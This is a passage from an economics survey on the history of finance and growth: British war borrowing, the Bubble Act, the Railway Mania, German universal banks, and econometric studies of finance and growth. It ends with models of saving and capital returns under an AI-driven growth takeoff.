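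To show how large the effect could be, they simulate an economy in which nobles and industrial capitalists both save 90% of their income. A pound invested by a capitalist creates three times as much capital as a pound invested by a noble, and there is no credit market between them. The capitalists start with 0.1% of all capital. The government always spends 13.2% of output on wars, but it covers different shares of this by borrowing:

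| | Borrows 2.4% of output a year | Borrows 1.2% | Borrows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio of debt to income | 228% | 94% | 0% |
| Capitalists' share of capital after 114 years | 50% | 18% | 7.5% |
| Years until that share reaches 70% | 125 | 177 | 278 |
| Fall in income per person over the first 99 years | almost 15% | 6.5% | none |
| Years to complete half of the rise in income | 171 | 196 | 225 |

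In Ventura and Voth's model, borrowing makes the economy poorer for a century and then speeds up its growth. They admit that British output per person probably never fell for long in the eighteenth century. They suggest that steady improvements in the rest of the economy, which the model leaves out, could have hidden the decline. That would reconcile the model with the evidence, but it would also make the model harder to test.

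Farm investment provides a better test, and its timing fits their argument poorly. By their own figures, farming's capital stock grew by £138 million between 1770 and 1810, while the government's debt was rising steeply. It shrank only between 1820 and 1850, after heavy borrowing had ended. *Apotheosis of the Rentier* describes near-balanced budgets from 1816 to 1819 and surpluses afterwards. In the mid-eighteenth century, most landowners had not yet moved much money into bonds. Some surely improved their land less because they could buy bonds instead, but high grain prices during the French wars seem to have attracted more money to farming than the bonds drew away.

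Ventura and Voth also argue that farming had been absorbing more investment than it returned, so the economy lost little when nobles stopped investing in it, but their arithmetic looks wrong. They put farm income from 1770 to 1810 at £217 million, count a fifth of that, £43 million, as the return on capital, and compare it with the £138 million invested. But their debt figures imply a GDP of about £350 million in 1815 alone, when farming was roughly a third of the economy, so £217 million can be only a few years' farm income. Over forty years, the return on farm capital was probably several hundred million pounds, well above the amount invested.

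The evidence on wages is mixed. Ventura and Voth cite estimates by Robert Allen in which labor's share of national income fell from 60% in 1770 to 47% in 1860, as they would expect. In Broadberry and de Pleijt's newer estimates, labor's share hardly changed. Wars also created jobs for soldiers, sailors and shipbuilders, which would have pushed wages up.

Their simulation contradicts Williamson less directly than it seems to, because he compared Britain at war with Britain at peace, while they compare wars paid for by borrowing with equally expensive wars paid for by taxes. Borrowing could have been the better way to pay for a war that still slowed growth. They also claim that Britain would have grown more slowly without its wars and debts, but all three cases in their simulation include the wars.

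The simulation does support the narrower point that the damage from public borrowing depends on where savers would otherwise have put their money. If nobles had been willing and able to lend to manufacturers, government bonds would have competed with cotton mills for their savings. Ventura and Voth agree that such lending would have brought the fastest growth.

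## Joint-stock companies, banks and investment manias, 1720–1914

A mill owner could start with a few machines and buy more out of profits, but a canal company could not grow this way because a half-built canal earns very little. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010) cites the 112-mile railway from London to Birmingham, which cost about £5 million in the 1830s, or roughly 1% of British GDP. No small partnership had that much money, so such projects needed savings from hundreds or thousands of strangers. For more than a century, English law made those savings hard to collect.

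### The South Sea Bubble and the Bubble Act

The South Sea Company had a monopoly on British trade with Spanish America, but its main business was government debt. In 1720 Parliament let it take over most of the national debt by offering the government's creditors its own shares in exchange. For every £100 of debt it took over, it could create shares with a face value of £100.

Suppose a creditor held annuities worth £1,000. If the shares traded at face value, the company had to hand over all £1,000 of the new shares. If they traded at twice face value, £500 of shares satisfied the creditor, and the company could sell the other £500 for £1,000 in cash. The directors therefore wanted the price to rise, so they sold new shares for a deposit of 10% or 20% and lent buyers money against shares the buyers already owned. A share with a face value of £100 rose from about £130 in January to nearly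 £1,000 in the summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. The government's debt became cheaper to service, but the bubble financed hardly any new capital.

In June, while prices were still rising, Parliament passed what was later called the Bubble Act. It forbade anyone to act as a corporation, or to raise capital in transferable shares, without a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence that the South Sea Company was involved in the legislation, and concludes that it served a special interest. The company was competing with dozens of other promoters for the same investors' money. Many later writers mistook the Act for a response to the crash.

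Historians disagree about how much harm the Act did. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes unchartered companies as helpless because they could not sue, and so could not enforce contracts or recover debts. According to *Mr Morice is said to appear at the head*, the merchant Humphry Morice asked five of London's leading legal experts in 1720 how he could still raise capital for a slave-trading company. They suggested several ways round the Act, but he let the project lapse.

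Over the following decades lawyers made one of these ways work, in which the members of an unincorporated company signed a deed that placed its property with a few trustees. The trustees could own land and go to court on the members' behalf, and the deed let members transfer their shares. Prosecutors almost never used the Act against such companies in the eighteenth century. But every member was still liable for all the company's debts, and lawsuits among so many owners were slow and costly.

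Canal companies avoided these problems by getting their own Acts of Parliament. They would have needed Acts anyway, since only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Turnpike trusts, which ran toll roads, also had Acts, but they borrowed against future tolls instead of issuing shares. Neither kind of project had trouble finding money, even though canal promoters' forecasts were poor. The promoters of Scotland's Union Canal expected it to cost £246,322 and earn £52,728 a year. By 1828 it had cost £448,956 and was earning £15,538.

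The Act therefore mattered mainly for businesses that were too big for a few partners but did not need compulsory purchase of land, such as mines, metalworks and insurers. Harris thinks its economic effects were limited, and Paul (2023, *Introduction*) finds his case persuasive for England. Still, companies that were planned but never formed left few records, and historians know about Morice's only because he paid for legal advice.

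### From repeal to limited liability

Parliament dismantled the old system in stages:

| Year | Change in English law |
|---|---|
| 1825 | Repeal of the Bubble Act |
| 1826 | Banks more than 65 miles from London may have more than six partners |
| 1844 | Most companies can incorporate by registering, but members remain liable for their debts |
| 1855–56 | Registered companies can limit each member's liability to the value of the member's shares |
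| 1858–62 | Banks and then insurers can limit liability too |

The 1844 law also required companies to show investors a balance sheet twice a year. Railways still needed their own Acts, which already limited their shareholders' liability.

Without limited liability, a shareholder who had invested £100 in a company could lose much more than that, even a house. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock, and most shareholders were ruined. Under unlimited liability, investors have to worry about how rich their fellow shareholders are, because the richest will pay most if the company fails. Limited liability removes that worry, so strangers can buy shares without investigating each other. It also moves some of the risk to the company's lenders.

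These reforms came long after the first cotton mills. According to Cambridge University Press's description of a later book by Harris, English company law hardly changed between 1720 and 1844, while less developed countries adopted more permissive laws. In *Political Economy, Interest Groups, Legal Institutions, and the Repeal of the Bubble Act in 1825*, Harris (1997) argues that neither free-market ideas nor the public benefit can fully explain the repeal, and that interest groups and the habits of judges also mattered. Established companies had reason to defend their privileges, and many judges distrusted transferable shares.

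Weak demand is probably the larger part of the answer, since manufacturers were slow to use the new laws. The historian Peter Payne estimated that limited companies made up at most 5% to 10% of important British businesses in 1885, thirty years after limited liability became available. As with the VOC, the law mostly followed what business already needed. If company law had been the binding constraint on British industry, firms should have adopted limited liability much faster after the reform.

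### The British Railway Mania

Railways needed outside shareholders from the start. In the mid-1830s investors put about £70 million into them, and share prices soon crashed, but the lines did well once they opened. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the episode as a rare case of a wildly speculative mania that made money for investors. By 1843 a few lines were paying dividends of 10%, while government bonds yielded about 3%. Many investors therefore concluded that they should hold on to railway shares when prices fell.

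Parliament contributed to the next boom, in railway shares. In 1844 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for railways, proposed to cap their profits and let the government buy the most profitable lines. After the companies protested, he postponed both measures for at least 21 years. *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller, 2024) compares daily share prices with news of this and other reforms between January 1844 and August 1845. Railway shares rose 63.5% over the period, and five episodes of news with statistically significant gains account for about a third of that rise. The largest gain followed a speech in favor of lower tariffs on grain, so company law can explain only a small part of the boom.

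Investors needed little cash to buy into a new railway. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) describes how subscribers paid a deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments, called "calls", when the company needed money for construction. Suppose a £20 share requires a £2 deposit. If investors think the fully paid share will be worth £22, the part-paid share sells for £4, because its buyer still owes £18. A 10% gain on the full price of the share has doubled the subscriber's deposit. If investors lower their estimate to £18, the part-paid share is worth nothing.

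Subscribers to new railway shares in 1845 gained 107% on average on the first day of trading. Campbell calculates that they would have gained only about 7% if they had paid for their shares in full. By the end of that year, 186 new companies had listed shares with a face value of £158 million. Investors had paid £15.6 million of this and still owed £142 million, about a quarter of Britain's GDP.

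Parliament approved enough lines to multiply the network several times over, and spending peaked two years after share prices did:

| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
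| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |

These figures come from Odlyzko. Campbell cites an older estimate of 6.7% of GDP for 1847. By either estimate, private investors moved about 6% of the country's output into a single industry within three years. In Odlyzko's data, total investment rose from 6% of GDP in 1844 to almost 15% in 1847, and railways made up half of the 1847 total. Britain's investment rate, averaged over decades, had taken about seventy years to rise from 5% to 10%. Those averages do not show how quickly savers could respond when they expected high returns.

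Because of promises made in 1845, investors kept paying after their enthusiasm had faded. If a shareholder ignored a call for payment for two months, the company could sue for the money or confiscate the share. Many people sold other shares to pay. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that shares fell 9.7% relative to the market in the week of a call. Over five weeks the loss was 4.7%, which suggests that part of the initial fall came from temporary selling pressure.

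### What the railway calls did to other borrowers

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill explained how railways contributed to Britain's severe financial crisis of 1847. Railway shareholders paid the instalments due on their shares by withdrawing bank deposits, which reduced the money available for loans, or by borrowing, which increased the demand for them. Interest rates rose, and soon only borrowers with the best security could get credit. The Bank of England's lending rate rose from 3% at the start of the year to 8% in October. Parliament had exempted short-term bills from the usury laws in the 1830s, so this time interest rates reflected the shortage of credit.

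Railways were only one cause of the panic. A failed harvest forced Britain to import large amounts of food, and the New York Fed describes how paying for it drained gold from the Bank of England, which then had to tighten credit under an 1844 law. The panic ended when the government told the Bank it could break that law. Railway investment was still £33 million in 1848, when credit was easier, so the calls on railway shares were probably not enough to cause a crisis by themselves.

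Railways did not clearly reduce other investment. Subtracting railway spending from Odlyzko's totals shows that other investment rose from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, faster than prices, then fell to £35 million by 1849, after the crisis. These estimates are rough, but they are consistent with Mill's view that most of the money would otherwise have gone abroad or into worse speculations. The railways seem to have hurt merchants who relied on short-term credit more than they reduced investment as a whole.

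### Who lost money, and why

Railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Shares owned by the novelist Charlotte Brontë, which originally cost £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Frauds such as the railway promoter George Hudson's false accounts made matters worse, but the main problem was that the lines earned too little. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%.

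Together these errors were enough to ruin an ordinary project. A line expected to cost £100,000 and earn a profit of 7%, the typical official forecast, needed revenue of about £11,700 a year if running costs took 40% of it. If revenue was 35% lower, at £7,600, and running costs took half, the profit was £3,800. On an actual cost of £150,000, that was a return of 2.5%, close to the average dividend of about 2.8% for 1849–58 that Odlyzko (2012) reports in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. People who had lent to railways, or held preference shares with a prior claim on profits, almost always did well.

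Campbell and Odlyzko disagree about whether railway investors should have known better. Campbell calculates that new railways needed to pay dividends of at least 5.2% to justify their peak prices. Established lines were paying up to 7.2%, so he thinks the new ones were not obviously overpriced. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out that there would not be enough traffic for all the planned lines. Both can be right, because investors judged each project separately and the danger was in the total. Each new line looked reasonable beside the existing ones, but those had taken many of the best routes and earned well partly because there were so few of them.

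Competition encouraged that mistake. Campbell and Turner argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* that established railways expanded to defend their positions against rivals. A company could sensibly build an unprofitable branch line to keep a competitor out, even though the two companies' shareholders, taken together, would have been better off if neither had built it.

### American railways and London money

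American railways raised money from overseas savers, who had even less chance of checking how managers used it. In the 1830s American state governments borrowed heavily in London for canals, railways and banks, and eight of them defaulted in the early 1840s. British investors then turned to railway companies, but mostly bought bonds rather than shares. A US Treasury survey found that in 1853 foreigners held 26% of American railway bonds and only 3% of the shares.

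Shareholders had good reason to distrust managers. In 1868 the managers of the Erie Railroad printed new shares to stop Cornelius Vanderbilt from buying control, which reduced the value of everyone else's. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan, whose father ran a bank in London, made a business of reassuring wary investors. In 1879 Morgan sold a large block of New York Central shares to British investors and joined the company's board to look after their interests. When companies operating about a quarter of American track went bankrupt in the 1890s, Morgan reorganized several of them, cut the interest they owed and put trustees in charge of the shares.

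By 1914 foreigners held about $4 billion of American railway securities. Yet the economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Cull estimate that foreign money financed only about 5% of American capital formation over the nineteenth century. London mattered more for railways than for the economy as a whole because it could supply very large sums to a few companies while American capital markets were still developing.

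### German banks and Gerschenkron's latecomers

German industry relied less on the stock market and more on universal banks, which took deposits, made loans and sold companies' shares. A steel firm might build a new plant with an overdraft that its bank kept renewing. Once the plant was running, the bank would issue shares for the firm, sell them to its own customers and use the proceeds to pay off the overdraft. Bankers often sat on the firm's supervisory board and voted on behalf of customers who owned its shares, so they knew much more about the firm than an outside investor did.

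The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron built a general theory on such cases in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Britain had industrialized slowly, with small factories that could finance their growth from profits. A country that started later had to build large, modern steelworks and railways at once, with less capital and fewer experienced entrepreneurs, so it needed stronger institutions to concentrate savings. Banks did this in Germany, but Russia was poorer still and few people there trusted banks with their savings, so the state did it through taxes in the 1890s.

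The German evidence for the theory that finance plays an active part in a takeoff is mixed. Germany's first railways and many of its early ironworks predate the big universal banks, most of which opened between the 1850s and 1870s. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 1996 that these banks supplied only a small part of industry's capital, since most manufacturers were not joint-stock companies and relied on their own profits. Caroline Fohlin compared firms that had bankers on their boards with firms that didn't. If the banks had relieved a shortage of funds, investment by the firms with bankers should have depended less on their cash on hand, but she found no consistent difference. Hugh Neuberger and Houston Stokes argued in 1974 that the banks slowed growth by favoring heavy industry over lighter industries that would have used the money better.

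Gerschenkron was probably right that large plants need more outside finance than small ones, and wrong to treat German banks as so essential. His latecomers could also learn from countries that had industrialized earlier, which the first investors in a new technology cannot do. A German banker in 1870, for example, could see from British experience that steelworks and railways could be profitable.

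### Whether manias pay for later growth

The economist Carlota Perez takes a kinder view of investors' mistakes. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. In the first half, investors chase the new technology and fund far more infrastructure than current customers will pay for. A crash follows, and governments reform finance. In the second half, she argues, ordinary businesses use the cheap infrastructure to transform the rest of the economy, as later generations did with the railways that shareholders financed in 1845.

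British traffic partly supports her view. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter during the Mania, but by 1856 it was back above its 1845 level, on a network more than three times as long. The public also gained much more than shareholders did. The historian Gary Hawke estimated that carrying the railway traffic of 1865 by other means would have cost England and Wales about 6% to 11% of national income. Since the capital invested in British railways was a little under half of a year's GDP in 1860, that implies a return to the country of well over 10% a year. That return is an average for the whole network, though, and the main lines that predated the Mania probably account for a large part of it.

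A mania can also help to justify its high share prices if they make capital cheap and the extra investment raises growth, as in a model by Ricardo Caballero and colleagues. But Perez's pattern fits the nineteenth century badly. Odlyzko criticizes her for leaving out the railway mania of the 1830s, which rewarded its investors. Another followed in the 1860s, so railways produced three manias rather than the one her pattern allows. In the boom of the mid-1820s, investors put £43 million, slightly over 10% of British GDP, mostly into Latin American mines and government loans, and the British public later regarded almost all of it as lost.

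Even the Railway Mania wasted a good deal of money. Parliament authorized nearly 9,800 miles of track between 1844 and 1848, and promoters spent heavily on lawyers and surveys for lines that nobody built. Rival companies also built lines to the same towns. The economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network and estimated that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have replaced the 20,000 miles that Britain had by 1914. Some lines that later proved useful would have cost the country less if companies had waited for traffic to grow before building them.

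How much a mania leaves to later users depends largely on how long what it builds lasts. Embankments and tunnels from the 1840s are still in use, while the chips that account for most of today's spending on AI data centres may be obsolete within a few years. A mania's losses can also make the next project harder to finance. For years after the Mania, British investors avoided ordinary railway shares and preferred bonds and preference shares, so companies had to promise fixed payments on lines whose earnings were uncertain.

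## Statistical studies of whether finance drives growth

Company and bank records show who paid for canals, railways and steelworks, but not how much faster a whole economy grows when finance works better. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing countries, industries, American states and English parishes.

These studies test two old positions, that finance drives growth and that it follows growth. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued in 1873 that England benefited from a money market that quickly sent savings wherever profits were highest. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1911 that bankers speed up growth by choosing which entrepreneurs get to try out new ideas. Joan Robinson argued the opposite in 1952, writing that "where enterprise leads finance follows". In her view, growing businesses want loans and banks expand to supply them. Economists still disagree sharply.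 *Finance and Growth* (Levine 2004) quotes two Nobel laureates, Robert Lucas, who called finance "over-stressed", and Merton Miller, who thought its contribution too obvious to discuss.

Successful economies would have large banks whether finance drives growth or growth drives finance, so a convincing study has to find differences in finance that growth did not cause.

### Comparing countries

The economist Raymond Goldsmith made the first large comparison in 1969. He measured the assets of banks and other intermediaries in 35 countries between 1860 and 1963, and found that these assets grew relative to output as countries became richer. He thought finance mattered, but he declined to conclude from his charts that it caused growth.

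King and Levine's *Finance and growth* (1993) compared 77 countries from 1960 to 1989. Its main measure was financial depth, the value of cash and deposits divided by GDP. Depth averaged 20% of GDP in the slowest-growing quarter of countries and 60% in the fastest-growing quarter. After allowing for starting income, schooling, trade and government policy, that difference in depth was associated with almost one percentage point more growth per person a year, about a fifth of the gap in growth between the two groups.

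To check that growth had not come first, they also used depth in 1960 to predict growth over the next thirty years, and it predicted well. By their estimates, if Bolivia had started with a depth of 23% of GDP, the average for developing countries, instead of 10%, it would have grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster, and its income per person in 1990 would have been about 13% higher. But the timing does not settle whether finance caused the growth, because people deposit money and banks open offices where they expect growth. Honest courts or a stable currency could also have encouraged both banking and growth. And depth measures the size of a financial system, not how well it allocates money among projects.

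Levine and two colleagues later tried to remove these influences with an instrument, something that affects finance but has no other connection with growth. They used the origins of each country's legal system, since many countries inherited their laws from a colonial power. In their results, a one-standard-deviation increase in private credit (roughly, moving from an average country to one with more credit than five-sixths of the others) added 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. But legal origins may also affect growth in other ways, because courts and laws affect much more than lending.

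Peter Rousseau and Richard Sylla (2003) extended the comparison back to 1850, using data on 17 countries up to 1997. Countries with more developed finance grew faster, and the connection was strongest in the eighty years before the Great Depression, when many of them were industrializing. However, most of the 17 became rich and kept good statistics, so the sample leaves out places where banks expanded and industry did not follow. Rousseau and Sylla also think the Dutch and English financial revolutions jump-started growth in both countries. The Dutch evidence fits this poorly, because the VOC's shareholders were financing a trade that was already booming.

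### Industries that need outside money

A drug company must spend for years before it sells anything, while a tobacco company can buy machines out of its sales. Rajan and Zingales (1996), in *Financial Dependence and Growth*, used such differences to compare industries within the same country. They measured each industry's need for outside money as the share of investment that American firms could not cover from their own cash flow. They assumed that large American firms could raise as much as they wanted, so that the shortfall reflected the industry's technology and not a shortage of credit. If finance drives growth, industries that need more outside money should grow faster, relative to other industries, in countries with good financial systems.

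In "Financial Dependence and Growth" (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that industries needing more outside finance grew relatively faster in countries with better-developed financial systems. They used data on 36 industries in 41 countries during the 1980s. Machinery makers, for instance, need much more outside finance than drinks makers, and Italy's financial system was better developed than that of the Philippines. The estimates imply that machinery's growth lead over drinks should be 1.3 percentage points a year larger in Italy than in the Philippines. For example, machinery might outgrow drinks by 2 points a year in Italy and by 0.7 points in the Philippines.

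This comparison cancels out anything that helps all of a country's industries equally, such as a stable government, but it also cancels out any benefit of finance that all industries share. It cannot show whether Italy as a whole grew faster, because machinery may have gained at the expense of drinks. Countries with good banks may also have other things that machinery makers need more than drinks makers do, such as engineers.

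### Bank branching in the United States

Until the 1970s, most American states restricted or banned bank branches. Between 1970 and 1994, 38 states relaxed these rules, in different years. *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (Jayaratne and Strahan 1996) compares the change in a state's growth after reform with the change over the same period in states that had not changed their rules. This comparison removes the effects of national recessions and of lasting differences between states.

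After U.S. banking deregulation, annual growth in income per person rose by between half a percentage point and one percentage point. *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* (Strahan 2002) repeated the analysis for 1976 to 1996 and found a gain of 0.56 percentage points, which is large relative to average income growth of just under 1.5% a year. The number of new companies formed per person each year also rose by about 10%.

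Jayaratne and Strahan attribute the faster growth to better lending rather than more lending. Before reform, a well-run bank could not easily expand into the territory of a badly run one. In states that had banned branches altogether, the more profitable half of the banks typically held no more than half of all bank assets. After reform their share rose to between 65% and 75%. Banks also lost less money on bad loans.

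The economist Donald Freeman objected in 2002 that states tended to reform their bank branching rules after a few bad years, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of branching. Leaving out the years just before reform makes the estimated gain much smaller. Strahan kept those years but estimated growth in them separately, and found only a slight slump before reform and almost the same gain afterwards. But neighboring states often reformed at about the same time, and allowing for regional booms and recessions cuts the gain by about a third, so the true figure is probably nearer half a percentage point than a full point. Other critics suspected that only banking itself had grown faster, but Jerzmanowski (2016), in *Finance and Sources of Growth*, shows that manufacturing productivity also grew faster.

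Longer-run evidence comes from an earlier reform, when half of the states significantly relaxed their limits on bank branches after the bank failures of the early 1930s. Quincy and Xu report in *Branching Out* (2025) that branch networks in these states owned over 40% of bank offices by 1940, up from almost none in 1920. Opponents of branching had warned that city banks would collect small towns' savings and lend them in the cities.

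Quincy and Xu compare counties on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar geography and markets but different banking laws. Manufacturing grew more on the side that allowed branching, and the gains lasted for decades. They came mainly from less developed places that had been short of credit. Banks' internal records show that money moved from branches with plenty of deposits to branches with more borrowers, and that small branches lent a larger share of their deposits than independent banks of the same size, so the opponents of branching were largely wrong. The November 2025 version of *Branching Out* adds that productivity rose without an overall increase in capital per worker, which means that the states gained by moving capital to where it was more productive. These states may also have changed other policies in the 1930s, and a border comparison cannot separate the effects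 of those changes from the effects of the banking laws.

### Country banks and English industry

Unlike London's banks, the small country banks were close to the early mills. In *Banking and Industrialization*, Heblich and Trew (2019) tested whether these banks contributed to industrialization. They used occupational records from 10,528 parishes in England and Wales outside London to see whether parishes where more men worked in finance in 1817 gained more industrial jobs by 1881.

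Because bankers may have chosen places with good prospects, Heblich and Trew needed an instrument. In the sixteenth century the Crown laid out six roads from London for its messengers, who changed horses about every 24 kilometers. The towns where the messengers stopped were no larger than other towns. Two centuries later, country bankers favored these post towns because they had to move gold to and from London, and the mail route was relatively safe. In 1817, post towns had about 38% more finance workers than similar parishes.

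On a logarithmic scale, that 38% is 0.325. The results imply that industrial employment in post towns then grew by 0.41 more on the same scale. If post towns grew faster only because they had more bankers, dividing 0.41 by 0.325 gives the effect of banking, about 1.27, so 10% more finance workers in 1817 led to nearly 13% more industrial jobs by 1881. A one-standard-deviation increase in finance employment raised the annual growth of industrial jobs by 0.93 points. Most of the benefit stayed in the bank's own parish and disappeared within 10 kilometers. Industries that used a lot of capital gained most.

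Heblich and Trew test the instrument in several ways. For example, places halfway between two post towns had no more bankers than other places and grew no faster. But their estimate is six times as large as the simple relationship between finance jobs and industrial growth. They attribute the difference to errors in the 1817 records and to a wave of badly placed banks that opened after 1800 and soon failed. Another possibility is that post towns had other advantages, such as inns, travelers and early news.

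They calculate that the result would lose statistical significance if being a post town directly raised industrial growth by 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. They consider so large an effect implausible because it is about as much as a parish gained from lying on a coalfield. But 0.1 is only a quarter of the post towns' total lead of 0.41. The evidence that country banks helped industry is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they helped.

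### Whether an economy can have too much credit

The gains in these studies came mostly where credit had been scarce or badly directed. In 2011, Peter Rousseau and Paul Wachtel showed that the link between finance and growth across countries faded once they added data from after 1989. They thought financial crises were the main reason.

Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2015), in *Too much finance?*, went further and argued that credit eventually harms growth. They let its effect change direction by including the square of credit in their equation:

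growth = a × credit − b × credit² + other influences

Here credit means private borrowing as a percentage of GDP. If *a* and *b* are positive, growth is highest when credit equals *a* ÷ 2*b*. Arcand and colleagues found that additional credit began to reduce growth once total credit reached 100% of GDP.

*Too Much Finance Redux* (Arcand, Berkes and Panizza, 2026) uses data on up to 130 countries from 1960 to 2019 and estimates the equation for every possible starting year, so that the result does not depend on the choice of period. Growth usually peaks when credit is between 70% and 120% of GDP. For 2000–2019, *a* is 0.0342 and *b* is 0.000142, which puts the peak at 120%. With these values, raising credit from 20% to 60% of GDP adds 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, while raising it from 120% to 160% subtracts 0.2. Without the squared term, the estimated benefit of credit in 2000–2019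 is a quarter of its 1970–1989 level and too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Finance and Growth*, which uses data on 40 countries from 1969 to 2019, Cecchetti and Kharroubi now put the peak substantially lower than they did after the 2008 financial crisis. In an earlier VoxEU column, they reported that credit booms do the most harm to industries that do a lot of research or own few physical assets. Lenders in a boom may prefer borrowers with property to pledge as collateral, and growing banks may hire skilled people whom other industries need.

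In *Further Statistical Debate On ‘Too Much Finance’*, William Cline questions what the squared term measures. Rich countries have more credit and also grow more slowly, because they have less catching up to do, so the equation could produce a peak even if credit did no harm. Cline showed that the same method would imply that countries can have too many doctors. Arcand and colleagues replied that more flexible methods, which do not force the relationship into a particular curve, also find a peak. Egert and Jawadi (2018), in *The Nonlinear Relationship between Economic growth and Financial Development*, found no point beyond which finance harms growth. Cho, Desbordes and Eberhardt (2022), who followed countries before and after they reached very high levels of credit, also found no such point.

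The evidence that extra credit brings smaller and smaller benefits is thus much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. How the credit is used probably matters too. Much of the increase in credit in rich countries since the 1970s has gone into mortgages, often on existing houses, and such loans do little to expand the capital stock.

### From one percentage point to twenty-seven

The main estimates are surprisingly close together, although they measure different kinds of growth:

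| Study | Change in finance | Gain in annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| King and Levine | Depth rises from 20% to 60% of GDP | Almost 1 point, output per person |
| Rajan and Zingales | Italy's financial system instead of the Philippines' | 1.3 points, machinery relative to drinks |
| Strahan | A state allows branching | 0.56 points, income per person |
| Heblich and Trew | One standard deviation more finance workers | 0.93 points, local industrial jobs |
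| Arcand and colleagues | Credit rises from 20% to 60% of GDP, 2000–2019 | 0.9 points, output per person |

World output usually grows by about 3% a year, so growth of 30% would require another 27 percentage points, about 48 times the gain from branching reform. King and Levine's linear estimate implies that cash and deposits would have to rise by more than ten times GDP. Arcand and colleagues' curve implies that no amount of credit would be enough, because going from no private credit to the level that maximizes growth adds about 2 points with the numbers for 2000–2019 and about 4.5 points with those for 1970–1989.

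Better finance alone has never come close to producing explosive growth. But these calculations cannot predict what finance would contribute during an AI takeoff, because the data contain nothing like one. After Arcand and colleagues trim the most extreme values, the fastest ten-year growth in output per person in their sample is about 8% a year.

Local gains also do not add up to a gain for everyone. Heblich and Trew calculate that if every parish had had a typical number of finance workers in 1817, industrial employment in 1881 would have been 160% higher. But industry already employed more than two in five men, so there would not have been enough men for the jobs. A parish or a state can attract workers and capital from its neighbors, which the world as a whole cannot do. Moving money from bad projects to good ones yields less as the bad projects disappear. Strahan found no sign that the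 gains from branching faded after five years, but his data ended less than ten years after the last reforms.

The estimates could also be too low for an economy with AI workers. By the earlier formula for the investment rate, investing another 1% of output adds a third of a percentage point to growth at today's capital–output ratio of about 3, but 1.5 points at the ratio of 0.67 in Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model. At the lower ratio, a financial failure would therefore slow growth by about 4.5 times as much as it does now. If lenders and shareholders failed to fund worthwhile projects equal to a tenth of output, growth would be 15 points lower.

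The studies are more useful as evidence of who would suffer if credit were scarce or badly directed. Such conditions did the most damage to industries that spend money long before they earn any, to new companies and to places with few banks. AI developers and data-centre builders spend heavily before they earn, and many of them are new.

The American reforms also show how a loss of bank capital can spread to other businesses. Strahan finds that when out-of-state companies could not buy a state's banks, a 10-percentage-point drop in the growth of those banks' capital went with a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points in income growth and about 5 points in the growth of new company formation. The connection disappeared after states let outside banking companies in, as one would expect if those companies replaced the lost capital. This suggests that the banks' losses were hurting local business, rather than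 the reverse. If a worldwide AI boom led to large bank losses, there would be no outside banks to replace the capital.

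## Models and asset prices on whether savers would supply the capital

The statistical studies cannot show how much people would save during an AI growth explosion, so economists have used two other methods. Some calculate how much households would want to save if they expected to become rich very quickly. Others look at interest rates, share prices and company investment for signs of what investors already expect.

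### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Someone who spends $80,000 this year and expects to spend $104,000 next year has little reason to save. People make their most important purchases first, so an extra dollar next year would buy something less important than an extra dollar does now. A borrower who wants this person's money has to offer a high rate of interest. Economists summarize the trade-off in a rule:

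r = ρ + θg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later. (The growth-diagnostics formula used ρ for the cost of finance.) θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

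The rule comes from a standard model of household saving, which *Data-Driven Automation* also uses. A household, like the planner in Epoch AI's GATE model, spreads its consumption over time so that it cannot gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to another. This requires its consumption to grow at a rate of (r − ρ) ÷ θ, which is the same rule rearranged.

With impatience of 2% and growth of 2%, the rule gives ordinary interest rates of 4% if θ is 1 and 6% if θ is 2. With growth of 30%, it gives 32% and 62%. These figures assume that growth and interest compound continuously. With yearly compounding, the rates are 33% and 72% for the person whose spending rises from $80,000 to $104,000.

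### Whether AI capital could pay such rates

AI capital might pay a 32% return, which ordinary capital could not. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, each dollar of capital yields about $1.50 of output a year when an AI worker costs $15,000. AI workers are themselves capital, so in the long run their owners receive nearly all of that output. If 25% of the capital wears out each year, the owners' annual return is about 126%.

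The rearranged rule shows how much growth households would be willing to fund at a given return. The table applies it to several costs of an AI worker, assuming impatience of 2%.

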